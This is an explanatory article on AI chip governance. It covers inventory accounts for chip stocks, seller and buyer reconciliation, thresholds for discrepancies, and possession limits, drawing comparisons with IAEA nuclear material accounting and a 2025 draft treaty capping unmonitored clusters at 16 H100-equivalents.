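# Tracking AI Chip Stocks: Inventory Accounts, Possession Limits and Verified Baselines

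## Who holds AI chips, and why governments might count them

Chip accounting is a proposed method for establishing how many AI chips each cloud provider and manufacturer holds. A company would declare its opening stock, inspectors would check the declaration, and the company would then record every chip that came in or went out. From time to time, inspectors would compare these records with a count of the chips in the data centre and with any legal or treaty limit on the company's holdings. Nuclear inspectors have kept similar accounts for uranium and plutonium for decades. The full system has not yet been put into practice for AI chips, although some parts, mostly records of sales and exports, are in use.

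An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centres. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor first developed for computer graphics. The American company Nvidia designs most of these GPUs. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

The number of chips matters because training, the stage at which a model learns from data, is a very large calculation that engineers spread over many chips at once. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of that period, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to reach that threshold. Twenty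 thousand of them would need 58 days at their peak rate, and perhaps two or three times as long in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Clusters of that size already existed in early 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s and puts its power draw above 25 megawatts, before networking and cooling.

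Compute governance means using computing power, or "compute", to influence AI. Sastry and colleagues divide it into visibility (seeing who can build what), allocation (steering chips towards some projects and away from others) and enforcement (stopping forbidden uses). Counting chips is a form of visibility, but it also helps with allocation, because a government that wants to ration chips has to know where they are.

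### Why chips are easier to count than data or algorithms

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Once a dataset or an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does little to limit access. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, is in only one place at a time and performs a finite number of operations a second, so nobody else can use the capacity that one customer is using. Whoever physically holds the chip can also cut off everyone else's access by unplugging it. OpenAI researchers wrote in 2020, in a line the magazine Asterisk later quoted, that chips come from physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable".

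Counting AI chips is also easier because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. By Asterisk's count, fewer than two dozen plants in the world can make advanced AI chips. A government that wanted to count new chips could therefore start at a small number of factories.

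Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote, doubted the whole comparison between AI and arms control. They argued in 2023 that the superpowers could count nuclear weapons because they were physical objects, whereas the main advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories. They are surely right about algorithms. Counting chips answers their objection only as long as the most capable models need large clusters.

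### One chip from design to data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory, so it orders the chips from TSMC, a *foundry* (a manufacturer of other companies' designs). TSMC prints many copies of the design on a silicon wafer and has custody of them throughout this stage. A packager then cuts the wafer into separate chips, joins each one to its memory and tests it. TSMC does part of this work itself, and specialist firms called OSATs (for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test") do the rest.

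Up to this point, the count is easy to reconstruct. The foundry knows how many wafers it processed, the packager knows how many chips passed the tests, and Nvidia, which pays them both, can obtain both figures. The manufacturer also gives each chip a unique number, which Asterisk describes as relatively hard to remove.

The chip next goes to a server maker, which typically mounts eight chips in one server. Nvidia knows which server maker took delivery, and the server maker knows who ordered the server. That customer may be a distributor or reseller that sells it on. Eventually a cloud provider or another operator installs the server in a data centre and usually rents out its capacity. The renters send their work over a network and never have custody of the hardware, although Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development takes place on rented chips.

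Some chips have far fewer holders. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a possible US chip registry before the 2024 election, found that most designers other than Nvidia and its American rival AMD were keeping their chips and selling cloud access to them. The designer is then also the final holder, and its own records cover the chip's whole route after packaging.

A chip that is sold leaves a trail of separate invoices. Each firm has a commercial reason to record its supplier and its customer, but little reason to record anything further along the chain. A buyer who moves a server to another country, sells it or scraps it has no ordinary business need to tell Nvidia. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, reports that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department had a reliable way to tell who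 possessed AI chips after export.

CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them to China. The reseller had a customer and a delivery address, and an inspector who visited before the chips were moved would have found them in place. Only a later count would have exposed the loss. The official defence was a list of banned companies that exporters checked their buyers against. Setting up a new shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but investigators can need years to expose one and add it to the list.

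### Stock, flow and a common unit

An inventory account needs a *holder*, meaning the company or body that has physical custody of the chips and is responsible for them in the account. The holder may not be the legal owner. For example, a bank can own servers that a cloud provider runs, in which case the provider is the holder. Customers who rent the provider's computing capacity are not holders, however much of it they use.

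*Stock* is the quantity held at one moment, and *flow* is the quantity that enters or leaves over a period. A provider with 40,000 chips in its data centers on 1 January has a stock of 40,000, and the 3,000 that arrive during January are a flow.

Counting chips one by one says little about computing power, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The usual remedy is the *H100-equivalent*, which expresses a mixed stock as the number of H100s with the same computing performance. One way to convert is through total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules. In simplified form, TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100 that is roughly 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. A figure from the news agrees: a US rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which TechCrunch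 equated with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, and 12,000,000 ÷ 750 is again 16,000. The conversion for a whole stock is then:

H100-equivalents = (sum over all chip types of number of chips × TPP per chip) ÷ 16,000

Suppose a provider holds 10,000 H100s and 4,000 newer chips with a TPP of 40,000 each. Each group comes to 160 million TPP. Dividing the total of 320 million by the H100's TPP of 16,000 gives 20,000 H100-equivalents from 14,000 physical chips. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what a cluster can do. For example, the H200 counts the same as the H100 although it has more memory. A chip account would therefore have to record the number of each model as well as the converted total.

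### The first proposals

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners that would track each chip from the factory, through cutting and packaging, to its final owner. Older chips posed a problem for the scheme because nobody had tracked them from the start.

Asterisk described a simpler version of the idea. A registry would use the manufacturers' existing numbers, list each chip's owner, update the entry whenever the chip changed hands, and record damaged and retired chips. A government agency seemed most likely to run it, though an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do so.

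*Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a short forum post, defines "stock and flow accounting" as declaring to regulators, accurately and in real time, who possesses which numbered chips, with penalties for undeclared or unauthorised transfers. It asks readers for precedents among physical goods that are economically important and useful to both civilians and armies, and whose owners must already register every transfer. The post lists nuclear material, firearms, some financial instruments, cars and real estate, and readers added controlled drugs in British pharmacies, aircraft and ship hulls. Few of these fit well, and the post notes that many of its own examples lack some of those traits.

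In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an international version of the registry. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would search the ledger for *diversion*, the removal of declared chips to an undeclared place or holder. Manufacturers would give every chip a physical identifier. The paper did not specify a method, because nobody had shown how to do this cheaply without harming the chip. It presented the registry as an illustration, and its nineteen authors disagreed about which of the paper's options, if any, were desirable. They worried that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the ledger, and asked whether small owners could be left out of it.

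Convergence Analysis thought registering new chips in the United States would be fairly simple legally, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market between them and the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Requiring reports of later transfers would be harder. The United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them, and would have to stretch the rule by which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object.

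### Three purposes for a count

Much of the disagreement about how strict a chip account has to be comes from people having different uses in mind.

A government enforcing export controls looks for particular chips that have gone to a forbidden buyer, so it can ignore chips that never leave the country. It needs to notice small losses, because even 2,400 missing chips make a serious case. It has some leverage over foreign holders who want to buy the next generation of chips.

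In domestic oversight, a regulator wants to know which companies inside the country could train a very large model. It can enforce reporting through courts and fines, and it doesn't need to find every small owner. Executive Order 14110 took this approach while it was in force, requiring companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in one data centre.

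Verifying an agreement between rival states is much harder. Each side would need to trust a figure for the other's whole stock of chips, and the government under inspection might itself be helping its companies to hide some. Customs files and company registers are good evidence for a domestic regulator, but they are weaker evidence when the inspected government keeps them. The possible gain is also larger. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Sastry and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of a rival's compute could prevent a repeat, but they add that openness could make a race worse in certain cases.

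### What exists in December 2026

Export licensing is the control that operates today. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the United States already required licences to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries, wherever in the world the chips were going. Licences can be granted, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

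On 19 November 2026 the Bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, brought a broader rule into force. It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted recipients headquartered in the United States. The exemption carries a reporting duty, and sources differ on who must report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter must, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must, and that the reports are monthly. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China and other restricted countries. Exporters must keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*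 (2026), and a data centre that later changes how it uses the chips may need a new authorisation.

Further up the supply chain, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* (2025) set out procedures for foundries and packagers. The November rule tightened these procedures, so factories now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-centre product.

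The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Nvidia will require some foreign cloud providers to use its location-tracking software. The Chip Security Act, which would make tracking compulsory, was before Congress in early December.

Almost everything on this list records a flow of chips, and usually only one part of it, such as a shipment across a border or a sale to a new customer. Such records cannot show how many chips a provider has today, because they leave out the chips it held before reporting began and any that have since left unreported. None of these rules requires a holder to declare its whole stock and let an inspector count it, and no treaty obliges the United States or China to tell the other how many chips it has.

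## How an inventory account for AI chips works

Records of sales and exports turn into an account of stock once there is an opening figure to add them to and a later count to compare them with. The arithmetic is ordinary stock-keeping:

book inventory = opening stock + production and receipts − shipments and retirements

discrepancy = book inventory − physical inventory

The *book inventory* is the number of chips a holder should have according to its records. The *physical inventory* is the number found in a count. A *retirement* is the permanent removal of a chip from the account, usually because it has failed and the holder has scrapped it. Most cloud providers buy their chips, so they report zero production and record every new chip as a receipt.

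### A year at a cloud provider

Suppose a provider starts the year with 100,000 chips, all of one model, and verified by inspectors. Its account for the year might look like this:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 100,000 |
| Received | + 24,000 |
| Shipped out | − 6,000 |
| Scrapped | − 2,500 |
| Book inventory, 31 December | 115,500 |
| Physical inventory, 31 December | 115,180 |
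| Discrepancy | 320 |

The provider has to explain a discrepancy of 320 chips, or about 0.3% of its stock. Theft is only one possible cause. Technicians may have sent 24 eight-chip servers back to the maker for repair without anyone recording the shipment, which would account for 192 chips. A clerk may also have recorded 12 servers as received in December when they did not arrive until January, which would account for another 96. Once the provider corrects both errors, its book inventory falls to 115,212 and the discrepancy to 32 chips, or four servers, which staff still have to look for.

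The late lorry caused trouble because the records and the count have to describe the same moment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), written for states whose nuclear material the agency inspects, has a fixed rule that any change on the day of the count is treated as coming before the count.

Totals can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A net shortfall of 320 could consist of 400 recorded chips that are missing from the building, offset by 80 chips in the building that are not in the records. The provider has to compare the two lists chip by chip, using the chips' identifiers. It then has 400 chips to trace and 80 to explain, which is more work but far more useful for an investigation. The same comparison is needed when the discrepancy is zero, because a holder could remove 400 H100s and replace them with 400 chips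 of an older model.

### False entries that leave the account in balance

Now suppose the provider really had 105,000 chips on 1 January. It declared 100,000 and kept the other 5,000 in a building that inspectors do not know about. After the year's movements it should have 120,500 chips in all, and a count of every site would find 120,180, a difference of 320. In the declared account both figures are 5,000 lower, at 115,500 and 115,180, and the difference is 320 again. With H for the number of hidden chips:

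(true book inventory − H) − (true physical inventory − H) = true book inventory − true physical inventory

H drops out of the balance whatever its size, so even careful counting at the declared sites will not reveal it. The hidden chips affect the balance only if they move. If the provider brought all 5,000 into a declared hall before the count without recording them, inspectors would find 120,180 chips against a book inventory of 115,500, a discrepancy of −4,680. An unexplained surplus is as serious as a loss because it may be the first sign that the opening figure was false.

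Several other false entries cancel out in the same way. The table shows the effect of 1,000 chips on an account that starts in perfect balance.

| What the holder does with 1,000 chips | Discrepancy at the next count | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Removes them and records nothing | 1,000 | The count |
| Receives them, books nothing and stores them elsewhere | 0 | The seller's record of the shipment |
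| Books them as scrap and moves them elsewhere in working order | 0 | Missing proof of destruction |
| Books them as sold to an accomplice | 0 | A count at the buyer's site |
| Leaves them out of the opening stock and keeps them hidden | 0 | Old sales records, or a search for undeclared sites |

Scrap is the easiest of these routes to close. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would count broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty's technical body had arranged to certify their destruction. If the provider in the example had certificates for 1,900 of its 2,500 scrapped chips, the other 600 would stay in its book inventory, bringing the total to 116,100, and it would have to show them to inspectors.

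### How nuclear inspectors keep the same account

The IAEA's inspectors call the discrepancy *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives the formula as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the total increases, Y is the total decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. This is the equation above in different letters. Each new period starts from the last physical count, so an earlier loss does not appear in the new balance. The cloud provider would start its second year at 115,180, and if it then lost nothing, its second discrepancy would be zero even though nobody had found the missing chips. For this reason the IAEA also defines a cumulative MUF, which adds up the figures from successive periods.

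Every nuclear account covers a *material balance area*, a zone in which the operator can measure whatever crosses the boundary and take an inventory of whatever is inside. Most facilities are a single area, but large and complicated plants often have two or more. Operators have to report movements across the boundary, but generally not movements within it.

A chip regulator would face the same choice of boundaries. If the provider had two campuses, with 900 chips missing from one and 580 unrecorded chips at the other, a single account would show only the net loss of 320, while separate accounts would show both problems. Separate accounts would require more paperwork, because every server moved between the campuses would be recorded as a shipment from one account and a receipt in the other. They also have a weakness that the IAEA knows from nuclear plants, where an operator can borrow material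 from another facility to cover a gap while inspectors are on site. Counting the chips at both campuses on the same day would prevent this, as would comparing the identifiers found at each.

The comparison with nuclear material is weaker for measurement. Some nuclear material comes in identifiable items, such as the fuel assemblies at a reactor. For these the IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero and investigates anything else, often finding a bookkeeping mistake. At enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants, the material is a gas, a liquid, a powder or small pellets without individual numbers. The operator has to weigh, sample and analyse it, and each step adds error. Material also sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate the amount. A nonzero MUF is therefore normal at such plants, and inspectors have to decide whether it is too large for measurement error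 to explain.

Nuclear inspectors compare the possible loss with a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

At a large plant, measurement error can be as big as a significant quantity. The IAEA expects a relative uncertainty of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance. If the plant handles 800 kilograms between two inventories, one standard deviation is 8 kilograms, a full significant quantity. Inspectors commonly treat a MUF as statistically significant only when it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. With the limit at three, or 24 kilograms, the MUF alone would reveal a theft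 of 8 kilograms only about 2% of the time. With the limit at two, the chance rises to about 16%, but a plant with no theft would set off a false alarm in roughly one balance out of 22. A thief could therefore take a small amount, leave the records accurate and rely on measurement error to hide the loss. The IAEA supplements the accounts with seals and cameras.

Finished AI chips avoid this problem because they are counted as whole units. The provider's missing 320 chips are 0.28% of its book inventory. At a uranium fuel fabrication plant, where the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.3%, a loss of that proportion would look like ordinary measurement error, but a data centre's inventory should have no such discrepancy. People do misread labels and skip cabinets, but a second count can correct those mistakes, and any chips still missing after that are physically somewhere else.

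Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists verified accounts as a similarity between nuclear and AI agreements. He leaves open whether states could afford inspections on the scale that AI would need. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, adapts the IAEA's itemised stock list into a "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centres. Companies would use it to report confidentially on their chips and their memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its present feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand such a report.

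### The manufacturer's account

A manufacturer's account is harder to check, because the thing it counts changes along the way. The foundry starts with wafers. Each copy of the design on a wafer is a *die*, and only some dies work. The share that works is the *yield*:

working dies = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers a month with 60 candidate dies on each, or 60,000 in all. If its true yield is 80%, it makes 48,000 working dies. If it reports 75%, it declares only 45,000 and can divert the other 3,000. Its account still balances, because the 45,000 declared good dies and 15,000 declared rejects add up to 60,000. One month of this would hide more chips than the 2,400 in the Malaysian smuggling case, and a year would hide 36,000.

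An outsider would find it hard to dismiss the 75% as a lie, because yields differ from wafer to wafer and usually improve as a foundry gains experience with a design. What counts as a working die is also partly a commercial decision, since a designer can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell it as a slower model. The foundry knows the true figure because it has test results for every die, whereas even an honest operator of a reprocessing plant cannot say exactly how much plutonium is in the pipes. To be sure that the foundry was hiding no more than 300 dies a month, an inspector would have to know its yield to within half a percentage point, since 300 is 0.5% of 60,000.

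Counting the rejects is one way to check. A foundry that claims 15,000 of them should be able to show 15,000 dead dies, and this one has only 12,000. It would have to fake the other 3,000 or say that it had already destroyed them. Scrap is a weak point in nuclear accounts too. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 4% at a separate scrap store and 25% at a waste store, compared with 0.2% at an enrichment plant. A foundry that may destroy its rejects with nobody watching can report almost any yield, so the rule about certified destruction matters even more here than at a cloud provider.

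Hidden dies also need packaging and memory before anyone can use them. If a design uses six stacks of memory per chip, 3,000 extra chips a month need 18,000 extra stacks, and the memory maker has its own sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists the equipment for making this memory and for advanced packaging among the things an international body should track.

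The packager keeps its own account, which has to include unfinished work. If it opens the month with 12,000 dies, receives 45,000, turns 40,000 into finished chips and rejects 2,000, it should have 15,000 dies left, some loose and some in half-assembled packages. An inspector who counted only finished chips would miss all of them. If the design puts two dies in each chip, the same 40,000 dies make only 20,000 chips, so the inspector also needs to know what goes into each product.

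Production time can also cause false alarms. A wafer can spend months in the foundry, so the dies finished in June come from wafers started in spring. If the foundry raises its monthly starts from 1,000 wafers to 1,200, at 60 candidate dies per wafer, a comparison of June's starts with June's output would show 12,000 candidate dies missing, although they are on wafers still in the plant. The account has to follow each batch of wafers from start to finish, or count the unfinished wafers at both ends of the period.

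Returned chips also complicate the account. When a customer sends back a faulty chip, the manufacturer should book it as a receipt and later record whether it repaired, resold or scrapped it. If it repairs and resells the chip without booking the return, its account will show two sales but only one chip made. A customer that returns 100 chips and gets 100 replacements has the same total as before, but 100 of the identifiers on its list are now wrong.

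Two recent proposals would have outsiders check chip manufacturers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspections of chip factories, including inventory audits, to confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims and makes nothing without authorisation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require manufacturers to report their output and sales to a global registry. Inspectors would check these reports against factory output logs, customs documents and large buyers' purchase records.

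### Matching the seller's record with the buyer's

Nearly every transfer leaves two records, one with the sender and one with the recipient. Nuclear operators already have to reconcile the two. The recipient first records the sender's weight, and if its own measurement differs, it reports a *shipper/receiver difference*. In the IAEA's example, the sender lists a drum of uranium oxide at 100 kilograms and the recipient measures 95, so the difference is 5 kilograms. The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts across sites and countries, and sends member states a statement of the results twice a year.

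With chips, the shipper and receiver can match identifiers instead of weights. Suppose the provider's suppliers report shipping 24,400 chips to it during the year, but the provider records receiving only 24,000. If it put the other 400 in an undeclared building, its own account would not include them, but comparing that account with the suppliers' reports would reveal 400 identifiers with a shipment and no receipt. Some of those chips may still be in transit at the end of December, so a regulator would allow a set number of days before asking questions. A receipt with no shipment may mean that a reseller failed to report, or that somebody made the chips without recording them.

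The draft treaty would add a third record by requiring governments to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. The treaty's technical body could also demand custody records. An inspector could then compare the notice with both the shipment and the receipt.

These checks fail if the seller and the buyer agree on a false number. Suppose the seller ships 25,000 chips and both sides report 24,000. Their records match, but the seller's books still list 1,000 chips it no longer has, so its next count will come up short. To hide that, it has to falsify another entry. If the seller is a reseller, it could claim to have received fewer chips, but its supplier would have to lie as well and would then have the same gap. The false entries can end only at a company that can obtain chips without buying them, which is a foundry or packager that understates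 its yield or overstates its scrap.

Collusion is therefore difficult when the foundry, the designer and the cloud provider are in different countries, under governments that do not want to help each other cheat. It is much easier in a country that makes its own chips for its own data centres, where one government can give every company in the chain the same instruction. Matched records would add little there, and inspectors would have to rely on what they found inside the factories.

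Some diversions can happen without collusion. In the Malaysian case, the reseller's and the shell company's records would have been accurate and matched each other, because the chips left for China only after delivery.

### How large a discrepancy should matter

No government or treaty has set a significant quantity for AI chips. A regulator could derive one as the IAEA did, by asking what someone could do with the missing material. If the worry is a large training run, the calculation is:

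chips needed = operations in the training run ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds available)

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If H100s run at 40% of their peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 8,000 of them could complete a run of that size in a year, and about 32,000 could do it in 90 days. The provider's 320 missing chips would need 25 years, so by this standard their loss hardly matters.

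Other standards are far stricter. The draft treaty would require any cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility, and 320 H100s are twenty times that limit. An export-control office would also want to know about 320 H100s. There is a factor of 500 between 16 chips and 8,000, and the right figure depends on the purpose of the count.

A limit for each holder would also miss losses that are small individually but large in total. If 25 providers each lost 320 H100s, the total would be 8,000, enough for the year-long run. A single holder could also remove a few hundred chips every quarter. The IAEA distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, in which a significant quantity is taken at once, from *protracted diversion*, in which it is taken in small amounts over a balance period. A chip regulator would need running totals for each holder and for the whole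 country.

Those totals should be in H100-equivalents, and the limit would need regular revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a capable model. If that requirement halved, half as many missing chips should cause alarm.

Chip accounting should probably have two limits. A holder should have to explain every missing chip, because an exact count is possible, but should face penalties only for a larger loss or signs of deceit. Fining companies for every lost server would give them a reason to adjust the count. Nuclear practice makes a similar distinction. The IAEA handbook says that material unaccounted for (MUF) is not in itself a sign of diversion, only an estimate of how much material might have been available for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes detecting anomalies as the main strength of material accounting.

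### How quickly inspectors must find it

The IAEA's deadlines depend on how long it would take to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Material that could be converted sooner needs more frequent inspections.

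Someone who diverts AI chips doesn't need to convert them, but does need a building with enough power and cooling, and then time to use them. Suppose someone diverts 32,000 H100s, takes 30 days to install them and trains for 90, finishing the run after 120 days. If inspectors need 30 days to confirm a loss before anyone can act, they have to count at least every 90 days to have a chance of stopping the run. With an annual count, a diversion on the day after the inspectors left could go unconfirmed until about nine months after the run finished. For the slower run on 8,000 chips, which takes 395 days including installation, an annual count would confirm the loss on the day training ended.

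Getting the chips back is even more urgent, because a smuggler can take servers across a border within days. No provider could count 115,000 chips every week, so matched records are more useful for this purpose. A regulator that allows ten days for delivery can ask about a missing shipment on the eleventh, long before the next count. The IAEA handles nuclear material in a similar way. A full inventory closes each balance period, and smaller interim checks help catch an abrupt diversion sooner.

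## Possession limits: ceilings on what one holder may have

An inventory account shows how many chips a holder has. A government could also cap that number, and the same account would show whether the holder had kept to the cap. A *possession limit* is the largest quantity a holder may have at any one time. If L is the limit and t is any moment since the account opened:

opening stock + receipts up to t − removals up to t ≤ L

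Suppose a provider may hold at most 50,000 chips. It starts the year with 48,000, receives 6,000 in March and scraps 5,000 in June. It ends the year with 49,000, which is within the limit, but it held 54,000 from March to June. An annual count in December would miss the breach, but the dated entries in the account would show it.

Several other numerical rules are easy to confuse with a possession limit:

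| Rule | What it restricts | How the provider could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Possession limit | Stock at every moment | Having 50,001 chips for a day |
| Export or purchase quota | Flow over a period | Buying 6,000 chips in a year when the quota is 5,000, even if it scraps just as many |
| Reporting threshold | Nothing, but the holder must report above it | Going above it without telling the regulator |
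| Limit on training compute | Operations in one training run | Running a small, lawful stock for long enough |

Under a quota, the stock grows until old chips leave as fast as new ones arrive. A country that imports 50,000 chips a year, each of which lasts five years, ends up with about 250,000. If the chips last eight years, the same quota gives it 400,000. A reporting threshold does not limit the stock. Under Executive Order 14110, a company could build a cluster of any size as long as it told the government.

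### Limits on nuclear material and chemical agents

Possession limits are routine in nuclear licensing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard licence for radioactive material lists each substance, its physical form and the maximum amount the licensee may possess at any one time. Before accepting a delivery that would take it over the maximum, a company has to dispose of some material or obtain an amended licence. Companies have good reason to request a limit above their usual stock, because a replacement may arrive before the old material leaves.

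US rules also require the seller to check, before shipping, that the buyer's licence covers the type and quantity of material in the order, but the seller may not know how much the buyer already has. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had set up a sham company, obtained a genuine licence and secured promises of several small quantities that added up to a dangerous one. Chip sellers would have the same problem. To enforce a possession limit at the point of sale, they would have to see the buyer's current balance or ask a regulator who could.

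Nuclear rules also have a way of adding up different materials, much as H100-equivalents add up different chips. The strictest US security requirements begin at 5,000 grams of weapons-usable material, calculated as:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

The uranium-235 counts only if it is in highly enriched uranium. A site with 2,000 grams of it and 1,200 grams of plutonium comes to 5,000. Reaching that total triggers extra security but does not cap the stock. The same weighting would work for a cap.

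The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits what a whole country may have. Its Schedule 1 lists chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few or no peaceful uses. A member state may have at most one tonne of them in total at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It also may not acquire more than one tonne in any year. Without this annual limit, a state could make a tonne, use it up in research and make another several times a year. Running a chip does not use it up in this way, so a chip agreement could rely mainly on a stock limit.

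The convention also sets smaller limits for individual sites. A state makes most of its Schedule 1 chemicals at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres. Inspectors can measure a vessel without knowing everything the operator has made in it. Certain other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare its production, though the amount still counts towards the national one-tonne limit. A thousand such laboratories making 99 grams each would produce 99 kilograms a year without declaring it, and only the government's own records could add that amount to the national total.

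Member states also report each year how much every declared facility has made, used and stored. Inspectors can therefore check the reported amounts as well as compliance with the one-tonne limit.

### Sixteen H100s outside a monitored building

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal for AI chips. This draft treaty, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would ban any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside declared, monitored facilities. The draft sets an H100's speed at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, slightly below the rounded 16,000. The limit is therefore a total TPP of 16 × 15,840 = 253,440. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the limit, and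 a third would exceed it.

This limit applies to a place or a network, whoever owns the chips. A company could have a million chips in declared facilities; outside them, the draft counts chips by group. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same location, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owners network them to work on a job together. MIRI chose 25 gigabits a second because it is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre.

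The number 16 follows partly from the draft's limits on training. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and *post-training* above 10²³ operations. Post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from inspectors. The earlier formula for the number of chips a training run needs also gives the time 16 H100-equivalents would take to reach each threshold. That time depends on the bit length of the numbers used, because an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

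| Assumption | 10²² operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak | 18 days | 183 days | 5 years |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% of peak | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 4-bit numbers, 50% of peak, newer chips | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |

MIRI's figures of 7.3 days and two years are correct under the 8-bit assumptions it uses, which it calls realistic but optimistic. The five-year figure is correct only for slower 16-bit training. MIRI concludes that people with undeclared chips could reach 10²² operations but would find 10²⁴ somewhat impractical.

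As the middle column shows, someone with 16 lawful, unmonitored H100s could pass the post-training limit in about ten weeks. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The possession limit therefore protects much less against illegal changes to an existing model than against the training of a large new one.

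The last row shows a mismatch between two of the draft's units. An H100-equivalent multiplies speed by bit length, while the training limits count every operation equally. A newer chip that can train with 4-bit numbers does four times as many operations per H100-equivalent as it does with 16-bit numbers. Training at such low precision is harder and may not suit every model. If it becomes normal, a holder within the 16-chip limit will be able to complete a prohibited training run in a year.

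A lower limit would lengthen all these times but be harder to enforce. MIRI thinks data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. The draft leaves open a later cut to eight, which would allow one H100 server and double every time in the table.

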